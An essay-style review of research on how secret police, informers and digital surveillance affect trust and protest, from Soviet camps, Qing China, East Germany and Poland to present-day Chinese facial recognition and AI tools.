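Former prisoners could also explain some of the distrust. By one historian's estimate, a third to a half of released inmates stayed near their camp, and between a quarter and a third of all inmates were ordinary criminals. Nikolova and colleagues reply that fear of ex-prisoners should have made people distrust strangers and trust the police more, and they find neither effect. This reply is only half convincing, because a former prisoner who settled in the town would be a neighbour rather than a stranger. But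 fear of crime doesn't easily explain why people near the camps distrust judges.

Nobody knows how trusting these places were before the camps. They had higher literacy than other places before 1917, and literate regions tend to be more trusting, so Nikolova and colleagues think their estimates are probably too small. They also randomly assigned respondents to imaginary camps 10,000 times and found an effect in about one case in 20, as expected by chance. This check has the same weakness as the shuffling test in the Stasi study.

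Even with these doubts, the results from the camps fit the betrayal explanation better than the Stasi results do. People near the camps distrust neighbours but not strangers, so the Stasi studies may have missed the relationships that informers damaged most.

### Persecution of writers in imperial China

*Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2019) suggests that punishment can damage civic life even without a modern network of informers. It examines 86 cases between 1661 and 1788 in which the emperors of Qing China punished people for writing or saying something they considered subversive. One man had written a poem asking why the clear wind, which cannot read, flipped through the pages of his book. Officials took this as an insult to the dynasty, because the character for "clear" was also its name. Another man got into trouble over the phrase "clear wind", but the emperor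 spared him at the last moment, noting that poets used it all the time.

Xue and Koyama compare prefectures before and after their first case. After a prefecture's first case, the number of local charities founded there, such as soup kitchens and societies that helped widows, fell by an average of 38 percent relative to prefectures without a case. The gap widened for four decades and then stayed about the same. People in the affected prefectures still trust others less and take less interest in politics, though this present-day comparison is more open to other explanations.

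People had an incentive to denounce one another, and many cases began as private disputes. But a denunciation became a case only if officials passed it up to the emperor and he chose to pursue it. When he dismissed one, the prefecture's first case could come decades later. Some prefectures in the comparison group may therefore have had denunciations too, and the affected prefectures differed in having a public and often terrible punishment. In one case the emperor had a 64-year-old dictionary maker and all his sons executed and 21 other relatives enslaved. The study therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of arbitrary punishment than that of informing.

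The loss of charities may have begun with fear of attention rather than distrust. Founding a charity made a man conspicuous, and after a case people had good reason to keep out of sight. The number of young people who went on to become well known for scholarship, art, medicine or similar achievements fell by 36 percent in affected prefectures. Xue and Koyama attribute this to people keeping a low profile, because there were too few victims to explain the drop.

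If fear of unpredictable punishment damaged trust, a state could do the same damage without informers by punishing people whenever an opaque classifier flagged their remarks.

### When machines and acquaintances both report

The claim that AI monitoring does not damage trust between people is most plausible when machines both collect and read the information and everyone knows it. Many real arrangements are less clear-cut. Suppose a man's doorbell camera films the woman next door and her visitors. If the police get the recording from the camera company, her neighbour has not betrayed her, though she may still stop chatting on his doorstep. If he sends it to the police himself, he has informed on her, and she will find a recording harder to dispute than his word.

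Cameras and reporting apps also make informing easier. The Stasi needed an officer to handle each informer, but an app can accept videos from anyone, and AI can sort thousands of them. If the state pays for useful reports, it adds the reward that the informers in Xu's story received. Penalties for silence could also encourage people to inform. Just Tech reports that China already deducts points from local surveillance agents who fail in their duties. A government that extended such a system to ordinary residents would give each of them a reason to watch the others. Chen and Zhan argue that digital monitoring in China already produces compliance partly through people observing one another.

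People may also blame a friend when it was software that caught them. Suppose that 100 people each send one risky remark to one friend, that five of the friends report it, and that the police visit everyone whose remark they learn about. If no software reads the messages, the police make five visits, and all five people are right to blame their friend. If software also catches 40 percent of the remarks, whether or not the friend reports them, the police make 43 visits, five to people whose friend reported them and 38 to people whom only the software caught.

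Someone who knows how much the software catches should put the chance that her friend informed at five in 43, or about 12 percent. Each visit gives less reason to suspect a friend than before, which offsets the larger number of visits. But someone unaware of the software will be sure that her friend talked. If all 43 people think so, 38 of them are wrong, and more than eight times as many people as before feel betrayed.

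Unnoticed digital surveillance leaves trust intact only as long as the punishments it leads to also go unnoticed. A police force with good software could deliberately spread suspicion by refusing to say where it got its information, much as the Stasi spread suspicion inside opposition groups.

### Assistants and companions

People also confide in machines. An assistant that remembers conversations, or a companion chatbot, can hold secrets that its user has told no human. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for a father who had died in the past year. The chatbot recalled earlier conversations and validated the participant's feelings.

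Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy during such conversations. A few kept to text because they thought speaking aloud made it easier to get absorbed and reveal too much. These are self-reports, but they suggest a change to Xu's theory. A companion gives many signs of a human presence, and people let their guard down anyway because the presence seems friendly.

If the company that runs a companion passed these confidences to the police, the user might well feel betrayed. The user would have an obvious reason to distrust the company, the government or chatbots in general, but it's less clear why they would lose trust in a sister or a colleague. Even small disappointments can make people suspicious of a chatbot. Some participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* doubted the chatbot's intentions when it seemed to offer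 sympathetic phrases instead of actual help, and one felt manipulated.

The damage could spread to other people when an assistant records information about people other than its owner. Suppose a man tells a friend a secret, and she later asks her assistant for advice about it, or her phone transcribes the conversation. She means him no harm, but his secret is now on a company's server, where the state may be able to get it. He may stop confiding in her even if he still thinks she is a loyal friend. If trust means being willing to rely on someone, he would then trust her less, although she hasn't betrayed him.

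A chatbot that poses as a human is the closest AI equivalent to the old informer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted with partners, one of whom was secretly an AI designed to win their trust. The experiment studied romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship before asking for money. A police force could use the same method to infiltrate a discussion group, far more cheaply than the Stasi could recruit people.

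The participants were asked how much they trusted their partner and people in general before they learned that one partner had been an AI. The experiment can therefore measure how much they trusted the AI, but not how much trust in other people they lost when they found out.

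## Whether secret police suppressed protest or provoked it

The reach and betrayal views both imply that surveillance keeps people out of politics. East Germans from heavily watched counties voted less and took less interest in politics after reunification, but the Stasi no longer existed by then. A secret police force that is still operating can also give people a reason to resist. Poland is a good place to look for this effect because its secret police faced Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew into a mass movement against communist rule in the 1980s.

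### Fear, disruption, anger and proof of loyalty

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) describe four ways in which surveillance could affect resistance.

Fear makes people careful. The Polish activist Eugeniusz Gatnar knew that officers were following him, and he kept telling himself not to cross the street on a red light and to validate his tram ticket.

Surveillance can also disrupt organisation. Once police know who leads a group, they can arrest or discredit the leaders, interrupt its communications and make members suspect each other. People who can't organise may resist alone, for example by shirking at work.

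Anger can push people toward protest. The writer Leopold Tyrmand found it "highly mobilizing" that an officer had a thick file on him and knew what Tyrmand had been doing in November better than Tyrmand did.

Finally, where anyone might be an informer, honest opponents need to prove that they are not. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it included an opposition group. The group's members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they let him join. The test isn't foolproof, because an informer could go on hunger strike with his handler's permission, but it led Świtoń to protest publicly.

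| Mechanism | Effect on collective protest | Effect on individual sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Falls | Falls |
| Disrupted organisation | Falls | Rises |
| Anger | Rises | Rises |
| Proving one is no informer | Rises | Rises |

### Strikes and Saturday work in Upper Silesia

Hager and Krakowski tested these predictions in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland. They counted the secret police officers in each municipality for every year from 1945 to 1989 and found officers in only 49 of them. Officers recruited and supervised informers, so the number of officers serves as a measure of surveillance in general.

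Hager and Krakowski measure protest by the number of Solidarity strikes, 276 in all between 1980 and 1986. They measure sabotage by the value of Saturday work, which the regime called voluntary but in practice required. Many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of the work in each municipality from 1975 to 1979, and Hager and Krakowski count a low value per inhabitant as sabotage.

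Across all municipalities and years, each additional officer was associated with 0.09 SD more protest and 0.07 SD less sabotage. Large towns have more officers and more strikes, so the protest figure could reflect their size. A stricter comparison of each municipality with itself in other years gives a larger estimate for protest, 0.16 SD. But only 182 of the 2,079 yearly observations contribute to that estimate, the equivalent of 26 municipalities over seven years. The police may also have sent officers to places where they expected strikes, which this comparison can't rule out. For sabotage, the same comparison would have left only two municipalities in the sample.

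To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski use priests as an instrument. From 1946 the secret police pressed Catholic priests into spying, often using compromising information about them. Collaborating priests reported on their parishioners and used confessions to find others the police could blackmail. In the Katowice area, the police had two informers at the start of January 1952 and 14 at the end of February.

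The Church, which opposed the regime, decided where priests served, and it had posted most of them before the recruitment campaign began. A town's share of corruptible priests was therefore largely random. Neither unrest in the 1940s nor data from the Prussian census of 1871 predicts where priests collaborated, which suggests that the police did not try harder to recruit priests in rebellious towns. A remaining worry is that a collaborating priest may have weakened his parish as a meeting place for the opposition, which would affect protest even without additional officers.

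Hager and Krakowski (2024) published a correction to their original results, which had seemed to confirm that surveillance increased protest and reduced sabotage. They had included background characteristics such as population and wealth when predicting the number of officers, but left them out when relating that prediction to protest and sabotage. Both steps need these characteristics. Otherwise, the predicted number of officers partly reflects a town's size and wealth, and the calculation attributes their effects to the police.

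| Method | Effect of one more officer on protest (SD) | Effect on sabotage (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All municipalities and years | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Changes within municipalities | +0.16 | Too few data |
| Priests as instrument, no controls | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| Instrument, controls in first step only (original) | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Instrument, controls in both steps (corrected) | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |

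The corrected effect on protest is 0.038 SD, with a standard error of 0.050. Hager and Krakowski reply that the instrument is only one of several pieces of evidence and that 216 municipalities are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate is indeed imprecise, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.06 and +0.14, a range that includes the simple estimate of 0.09. But they used the instrument to show that the police caused the strikes, and the corrected result no longer shows this. Larger towns had more strikes in the corrected model and presumably had more priests who could collaborate, so town size may account for much of the original result.

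The effect on sabotage remains after the correction and becomes larger, but it is not completely secure. Hager and Krakowski built another version of the instrument from compromising information on 57 priests, and after the correction this version shows no significant effect on either outcome. The value of Saturday work may also have been higher in industrial towns for reasons unrelated to effort, although the controls should account for some of that.

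### Why sabotage fell

None of the four mechanisms predicts both more protest and less sabotage, so Hager and Krakowski propose that protest leaders made their members behave so the regime would have no excuse for violence. Solidarity organisers banned drinking, posted guards against theft and damage during strikes, and checked that members turned up for Saturday work.

The dates fit this explanation badly, because the sabotage figures end in 1979 and Solidarity was founded in 1980. Earlier opposition groups may have imposed similar discipline, but they were much smaller. The explanation also depends on surveillance having increased protest, which is now doubtful.

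Fear is a simpler explanation. Hager and Krakowski reject it mainly because their interviewees did not mention it as a cause and because sabotage was also lower where officers had no orders to monitor it. But workers could hardly have known an officer's orders, so fear could have deterred them there too. In the 62 dissident testimonies they analysed, the emotion most closely linked to surveillance was anger, which is what we would expect from people whom fear had failed to stop. Those who gave up early left fewer memoirs. One activist, Janusz Wiśniewski, stopped all union work after his first encounters with the secret police, and friends described him as paralysed by fear.

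The four mechanisms can together explain the corrected results if fear reduced sabotage but anger offset fear's effect on protest. The data can't show that this happened.

### Secret police and protest in 111 countries

Evidence from a much larger group of countries suggests that secret police reduce protest. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) study 111 non-democracies from 1962 to 2010 (3,251 country-years). They combine eight datasets into a single scale of protest and compare each country's protest levels in years with and without secret police, allowing for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War.

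Having a secret police force lowers protest by 0.27 points on this scale, which is more than protest fell in South Africa after its first multiparty election in 1994. The estimate hardly changes when Choulis and colleagues control for population, income, economic growth, excluded ethnic groups, civil wars and coup attempts.

The estimate becomes less precise when Choulis and colleagues compare only years under the same regime. Much of the evidence therefore seems to come from changes of regime, when new rulers often dissolve the secret police they inherit. New rulers may also free the press and legalise the opposition, which would increase both protest and the reporting of it. Choulis and colleagues find similar results with methods that check for earlier trends, but these methods cannot fully separate the effect of dissolving the secret police from the effects of other changes that come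 with a new government.

They also measure more than surveillance. To count as secret police, an agency must target political opponents, answer directly to the ruler, operate in secret, specialise in political intelligence and use violent methods such as torture, arbitrary arrest or disappearances. An agency that used software to read everyone's messages but used no violent methods would not count.

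The Polish and international results can both be correct. Poles throughout the country knew that the secret police existed, including people in the 248 municipalities that never had an officer. If this knowledge frightened people everywhere, a comparison between municipalities would miss that effect. It could show only whether an additional officer made strikes more or less likely in a town where people were already afraid.

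### More informers, fewer political prisoners

Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, argues that in a state like the GDR, more surveillance reduced the number of dissidents sent to prison.

His argument concerns what police do when they are unsure who opposes the regime. If they suspect 100 people, of whom 20 are really opponents, a government determined to miss nobody imprisons all 100. If informers then identify the 20, it can release or ignore the other 80. A more cautious government, which imprisons only confirmed opponents, would make more arrests as its information improved. Steinert places the GDR among the governments determined to miss nobody. He also expects well-informed police to replace prison with hidden harassment, the *Zersetzung* described earlier, because it provokes less anger and informers can help carry it out.

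Steinert compares East German counties between 1984 and 1988, measuring infiltration by the number of informers per inhabitant and per person under investigation. Heavily infiltrated counties had about five fewer political imprisonments than lightly infiltrated ones. The result holds when he controls for the number of people the Stasi had registered as likely dissidents, and for bugged flats and tapped telephone calls in the district. Counties with more informers per inhabitant also had more cases of *Zersetzung*, though this result is not statistically significant in some of his checks.

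There may have been fewer prisoners because informers frightened people out of doing anything that would get them arrested, rather than because the Stasi had become more accurate. Steinert doubts that fear was the reason, because East Germans are unlikely to have known how many informers their own county had. Other differences between counties could also explain the result. Informer numbers changed so little over time that 98 percent of their variation is between counties, and heavily watched counties were smaller and more rural. Steinert also uses reception of West German television as an instrument for the number of informers, but television could have changed people's opinions of the regime too.

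Counties with more political prisoners tended to join the 1989 protests earlier. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, studied when protests began in 69 counties. After controlling for population, urbanisation and the number of registered dissidents, they found that a county with 60 political prisoners between 1985 and 1988 joined about a week earlier than one with nine. Former prisoners told Steinert and Dworschak that arrests had angered friends and colleagues, and that relatives brought home news of how badly prisons treated people.

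A state that replaced prison with quieter punishments might therefore avoid some of the anger that leads people to protest. If both estimates are right, this could have delayed protest in East Germany by only a few days.

### Why the Stasi could not stop the protests of 1989

In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which the regime put down with help from Soviet forces. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) reports that mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. The Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* describes a gathering of about 1,200 people at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig on 4 September 1989. On 6 November, more than 300,000 people demonstrated in the city, and the Berlin Wall fell within days.

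The Stasi had informers throughout the churches and opposition groups, and one pastor who worked for it had infiltrated the networks that smuggled Bibles into the Soviet bloc. But by 1989 people wanted far greater changes than the regime could offer, and the agents "couldn't do anything with the information", according to an interview in Religion News Service's *When pastors were spies* (2019).

People may hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification. Because everyone does it, each person underestimates how many others feel the same, and a government that looks unshakeable can collapse after the opposition appears to grow slightly. Surveillance reinforces this pretence in ordinary times, but it also leaves the government vulnerable if something makes people stop pretending.

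A small mathematical example from Lohmann shows how sudden the change can be. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, which happens if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and takes part only if the chance of being the decisive third person is greater than that cost. If p is the probability that any one of them revolts, their expectations are consistent with each other when

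36 × p² × (1 − p)⁷ = p.

The left side of the equation is the chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt. The equation has three solutions in the relevant range: 0, about 0.04 and about 0.28. The regime's chance of falling is zero in the first case, about 0.5 percent in the second and 57 percent in the third. The people, their costs and their wishes are the same in all three cases, and only what they expect each other to do differs.

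Surveillance can be added to the example by supposing that the threat of detection and punishment multiplies everyone's cost by m, which changes the right side of the equation to m × p. Once m exceeds about 1.77, the only solution is zero, and nobody revolts. If m then falls from 1.8 to 1.7, revolt becomes possible again. Deterrence can therefore look complete for decades and then fail after a modest drop in the expected punishment, even if the police know as much as ever. This shows why a long period without protest is poor evidence that a regime is safe. But a model of ten people can't explain a crowd of 300,000, in which hardly anyone is decisive, and Lohmann says that such crowds are a challenge for this whole approach.

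In East Germany, expected punishment fell because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that his country would no longer intervene in its satellite states. Thousands of people gathered in Leipzig on 9 October, and the authorities did not attempt a crackdown, according to the publisher's summary of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a book by Opp, Voss and Gern. Lohmann's earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets the Monday demonstrations as a source of public information about the regime. Each time a large crowd went home unharmed, other people would also have learned that the risk had fallen.

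The authorities could not stop the protests by arresting the organisers either. Opp, Voss and Gern argue that no group organised the crowd of 9 October. But Buggle, Deter and Lange, in *Networks of Dissent*, traced the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors and found that personal links between them made protest up to 4.9 percentage points more likely to spread from one city to another in a given week. Berlin School of Economics' *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?* reports that there would have been about 30 percent fewer protests without these links, and that the links mattered even where the Stasi had many informers. Pastors who had studied or worked in the same place a few years apart had no such effect, so shared backgrounds alone don't explain the effect.

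The East German regime survived the revolt of 1953 with a small secret police force and the help of Soviet troops. In 1989 it had one of the largest secret police forces in the world relative to its population, but the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the regime fell. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that surveillance can't replace a credible threat of force in a crisis.

### Which mechanisms need human agents

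Surveillance frightens people when they believe the state will find out what they did and punish them for it, and software can find out without human agents. In Xu's experiment, server monitoring lowered students' expectations of others almost as much as informers did.

Software can do part of the work of disrupting an organisation by mapping its contacts, identifying its leaders and alerting police to its next meeting. Spreading rumours and stirring up quarrels from inside used to require a trusted member, but a chatbot posing as one might now do it online. Both methods work less well against a crowd without organisers.

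Surveillance angers people only if they discover it. Polish officers were often clumsy enough to give themselves away. In 1989 students caught an agent secretly taking pictures at a conference, handed him a card with the names and photographs of all the members of their local association, and sent him out. Hager and Krakowski expect digital surveillance to provoke less anger because it is harder to see and people can escape it by staying offline. Since they wrote, cameras and phone tracking have made surveillance much harder to escape, which could increase anger among people who know about it. A leak or a wrongful arrest could also reveal the surveillance to everyone at once.

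Only the wish to prove one's loyalty to fellow opponents clearly depends on human informers. If the state relies on software alone, opponents no longer need to protest in public, for example by going on hunger strike, to show that they aren't informers, while their reasons to stay at home remain. Given the corrected Polish results, nobody knows whether losing this motive would reduce protest by much.

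AI could also change what happens in a crisis. The Stasi could do little with the names of 300,000 demonstrators, because punishing them would have taken enormous numbers of police officers, prison places and willing officials. Software could bar all of them from public transport overnight, as in Weber's scenario. That might frighten people into staying home, or it might give all 300,000 a new grievance at once.

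## What digital surveillance has done to protest and repression in China

Chinese cities and counties adopted digital surveillance at different times and left records of what they bought, so researchers can compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. Most of the evidence concerns police databases, cameras and facial recognition between about 2005 and 2020. None of it measures what happens when language models read people's messages.

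### Unrest leads to purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether unrest falls afterwards. They matched three million contracts that Chinese governments at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that develop facial recognition. This left 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

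Their figures on unrest come from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. It contains 9,267 unrest events between 2014 and 2020 in the Chinese prefectures they study (a prefecture is an administrative unit between a province and a county). Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, for instance for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott something.

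When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), its security agencies awarded roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter. That is an increase of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts. The average prefecture had 2.4 events in a quarter, so rises of this size must have been rare outside a few prefectures with frequent unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests officials were reacting to it.

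A third factor could still cause both unrest and purchases of facial recognition. A building boom, for example, might lead to evictions that people protest against and also bring in tax money for new technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives police no reason to buy facial recognition. Because a storm can only stop a protest that people would otherwise have held, they combined each prefecture's weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. They then related purchases only to the unrest that these predictors explain.

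This method gives an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 SD, nearly twice as large as the simple comparison. This estimate is not very stable, because it depends on how the method randomly divides the data. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. It's fairly safe to conclude that unrest leads to purchases, and the effect is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.4.

*Protest and repression in China's digital surveillance state* (Rothschild 2024) found a similar pattern using protest data from Chinese social media instead of news reports. Local governments spent more on digital surveillance where there had been a lot of protest. The protesters' demands made no significant difference to spending, but their methods did, and violent protests led to much larger purchases. Officials seem to have cared mostly about disorder, since spending would presumably have varied with the demands if they had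 wanted to silence particular opinions.

Rothschild also objects that Beraja and colleagues define security contracts too broadly, because police departments buy office supplies and hire assistants. The objection is only partly fair, because Beraja and colleagues count only contracts with facial-recognition companies. These companies are unlikely to sell office supplies, though some sell ordinary hardware.

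### What the purchases did to later unrest

Since governments buy facial recognition where there is trouble, a simple comparison would make it look as if the technology caused the trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore ask whether it weakens the effect of weather that favours unrest. They estimate

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + controls,

where "AI" is the facial recognition a prefecture's security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, one SD more of such weather raises unrest by 0.92 SD (β₂). β₃ is −0.23, so in a prefecture with one SD more AI, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69 SD, a quarter less. In the simplest version of the model β₃ is only marginally significant, but it passes the usual test once they control for population.

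Facial recognition needs images. When Beraja and colleagues measure AI and high-resolution cameras together, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cuts the effect of weather on protest by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition do not reduce it.

These results are evidence that AI made the worst quarters less bad, but they don't show that total unrest fell. The weather scale has an average of zero, so β₁ is the difference in unrest associated with AI in average weather. It is −0.008 SD, which is practically nothing. For AI and cameras combined it is +0.25 SD, meaning that places with more of both had more unrest in average weather. This is probably because officials buy the technology where they expect trouble, so β₁ can't be read as the technology's effect.

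Beraja and colleagues test several other explanations. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools does not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, so general enthusiasm for technology is probably not the reason. A history of unrest doesn't weaken it either, nor does a local leader with good prospects of promotion. More police officers don't explain the result, because departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, with a larger share in desk jobs, and controlling for police hiring hardly changes it.

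The bundled treatment problem remains, however, because purchases of facial recognition are not random, even though the weather is. A police chief who orders it after a riot may also recruit informants, pay off the ringleaders and pressure the local newspaper, and these measures would not appear in the contracts.

### What the contracts did for the companies

About 14 percent of the facial-recognition companies won at least one security contract. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, these companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49 percent increase. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Before the contract, these companies had not been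 growing faster than others.

One explanation is that police work gives companies access to huge numbers of images for training their software, and what they learn is also useful in shops and office buildings. Security contracts increased software output more than contracts with other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest, by almost ten products after two years. The difference shrinks to four products and is no longer statistically significant when Beraja and colleagues control for company size and contract value, though police work may help companies partly because the contracts are valuable. Companies that won security contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in a group where only 1 percent had exported at all.

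Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other companies suffered. Companies that never won a contract released 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture, more than twice the gain of the contract winners. Unrest is unlikely to have caused such a large gain. It was probably more common in cities with a booming AI industry, which could also inflate the estimate for the winners. An estimate that uses only the unrest predicted by the weather is less open to this problem and still shows the winners releasing about nine additional products.

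If these results are right, unrest leads to police contracts, and those contracts lead to better software, which helps the police handle later unrest and also sells abroad. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

### Arresting a few instead of pleasing everyone

Better information about opponents may also change how a government treats everybody else. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu argues that dictators provide clinics and pensions partly because they don't know who their enemies are. A protest usually needs radicals to start it and moderates to join it. Public services can win over the moderates, who are cheaper to satisfy. Arresting the radicals would be cheaper still if the dictator could identify them, but citizens hide their opinions.

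In an invented example, a county has 100 discontented people, ten radicals and 90 moderates. A clinic that would satisfy the moderates costs 300, and each arrest costs 10. If the police can't tell the two groups apart, they have to arrest all 100 people to be sure of catching the radicals, which would cost 1,000, so the county builds the clinic instead. If surveillance identifies the ten radicals, arresting them costs only 100. The county then arrests them and doesn't build the clinic, so the moderates lose it even though none of them is arrested.

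More generally, if q is the share of those arrested who really are radicals, catching all ten costs 100/q. This is cheaper than the clinic when q is above one third, so the police can be wrong about nearly two of every three people they arrest and the county still saves money. The calculation leaves out the anger that wrongful arrests cause, which might make the clinic the better choice again.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a surveillance project that China's police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population records to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. The second phase put networked street cameras into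 some 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. The table compares changes in places with the system to changes in places without it.

| Outcome | Phase | Change relative to other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | +4% to +12% |
| Welfare spending | First | −31 million yuan |
| Agricultural spending | First | −10 million yuan |
| Education spending | First | No significant change |
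| Political prisoners per year | Second | +0.08 to +0.10 (average 0.13) |
| Hospital beds | Second | −2.4% |
| Grain harvest | Second | −4.7% |
| Welfare centres and their beds, pupils in school | Second | No significant change |

The ranges come from two methods, a before-and-after comparison and a model that controls for the previous year's level. The model usually gives the smaller figure. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the project itself does not account for the additional security spending. The increase in political prisoners is tiny in any single county but comes to about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties, counting only the cases that human rights groups knew about. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the dissidents, or people had learned to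 hide from the cameras.

The evidence on repression is reasonably good, because spending and arrests followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the systems came into use. But Xu identifies the 40 early prefectures by awards the ministry gave them for excellent work on the project, so they may have had more eager police forces. The spending data also end in 2007, two years after the first phase.

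It is plausible that surveillance makes ordinary citizens poorer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it leads to arrests. The negative figures for public services mean slower growth than elsewhere, not cuts. Of the camera study's five measures of welfare, health and schooling, only hospital beds changed significantly. Much of the remaining evidence is about harvests, which are an odd measure of how hard a government tries to please people. The cameras were also in towns, where building may have been taking over farmland anyway, although Xu controls for land area and for industrial and agricultural output.

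### Cameras, algorithms and the people who follow up

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the finding that cameras achieve little without software. It used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-level photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, but there are signs that some protesters moved a few streets away.

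The paper's explanation is that a camera makes people careful only while they are near it, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest starts. Stasi officers hoped that informers inside opposition groups would let them do the same. The result is a correlation, however, and cities that buy facial recognition differ from others in many ways.

An alert prevents a protest only if somebody acts on it, which is one reason Pei thinks China's system depends on manpower. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* reports that official plans call for as many as 1.4 million grid managers to patrol neighbourhoods. Their motto is to settle small matters within the grid. In Zhaowen Guo's analysis for Just Tech, cameras and human agents both reduce the number of protests, but only the agents make a complaint less likely to grow into unrest.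 In many neighbourhoods, an agent loses between two and five of ten monthly points for failing to settle a complaint, compared with one for failing to keep patrol records.

Much of AI's contribution to repression may come from making human watchers do their jobs. Agents can shirk, and Polish secret police chiefs struggled to tell real informers from names on a list. Software makes shirking easier for superiors to notice. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the sociologist Han Zhang's study of 51,611 procurement contracts. Many Chinese cities track grid workers by smartphone and make them upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Cities that introduced such monitoring saw significantly fewer protests. Zhang argues that monitoring the workers costs less than watching the whole population and that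 the public minds it less.

A country that buys Chinese equipment does not get this workforce. Pei told The Diplomat that authoritarian buyers would substantially improve their surveillance but wouldn't match China's, because they lack the party's organisation.

### Protests missing from the data

All the protest studies count only events that somebody reported and censors did not remove, which could produce a false result. In another invented example, two cities each have four protests in a quiet quarter of the year and 20 in a restless one. The first city reports them all. The second has bought facial recognition, which has no effect on protests, but the city also keeps 25% of all protests out of the news, so researchers count three and 15. The measured increase is 16 in the first city and 12 in the second, 25% smaller, as if facial recognition had prevented protests.

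Beraja and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, censors generally left reports of local unrest alone. Their counts are also close to Radio Free Asia's, and the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. This is a decent defence for news reports up to 2020, but it would be much weaker for more recent social media posts. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) found that two thirds of 2,970 posts about protests had disappeared from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Censors most often removed posts about petitioners, injured people and their families, Beijing or Xinjiang, and police violence.

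The 2026 counts show how misleading such data can be. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests and similar events between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. In February the internet regulator had ordered platforms to take down content that "incites negative feelings", and Douyin posts about protests then fell by an estimated 50 percent. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives a count of 948 for July to September, still 33 percent lower than a year earlier. Someone who saw only the totals might attribute the decline to the language models that police bureaus adopted in 2025.

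### Language models, drones and other countries

There is evidence that the newest tools are being used, but hardly any evidence of their effects. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that the banned users behind the "Peer Review" monitoring tool used ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. Their sales material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). Police in Tibet have bought fleets of drones for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest, according to a study of tenders summarised in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026). Nobody has yet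 compared protest in places with and without these tools.

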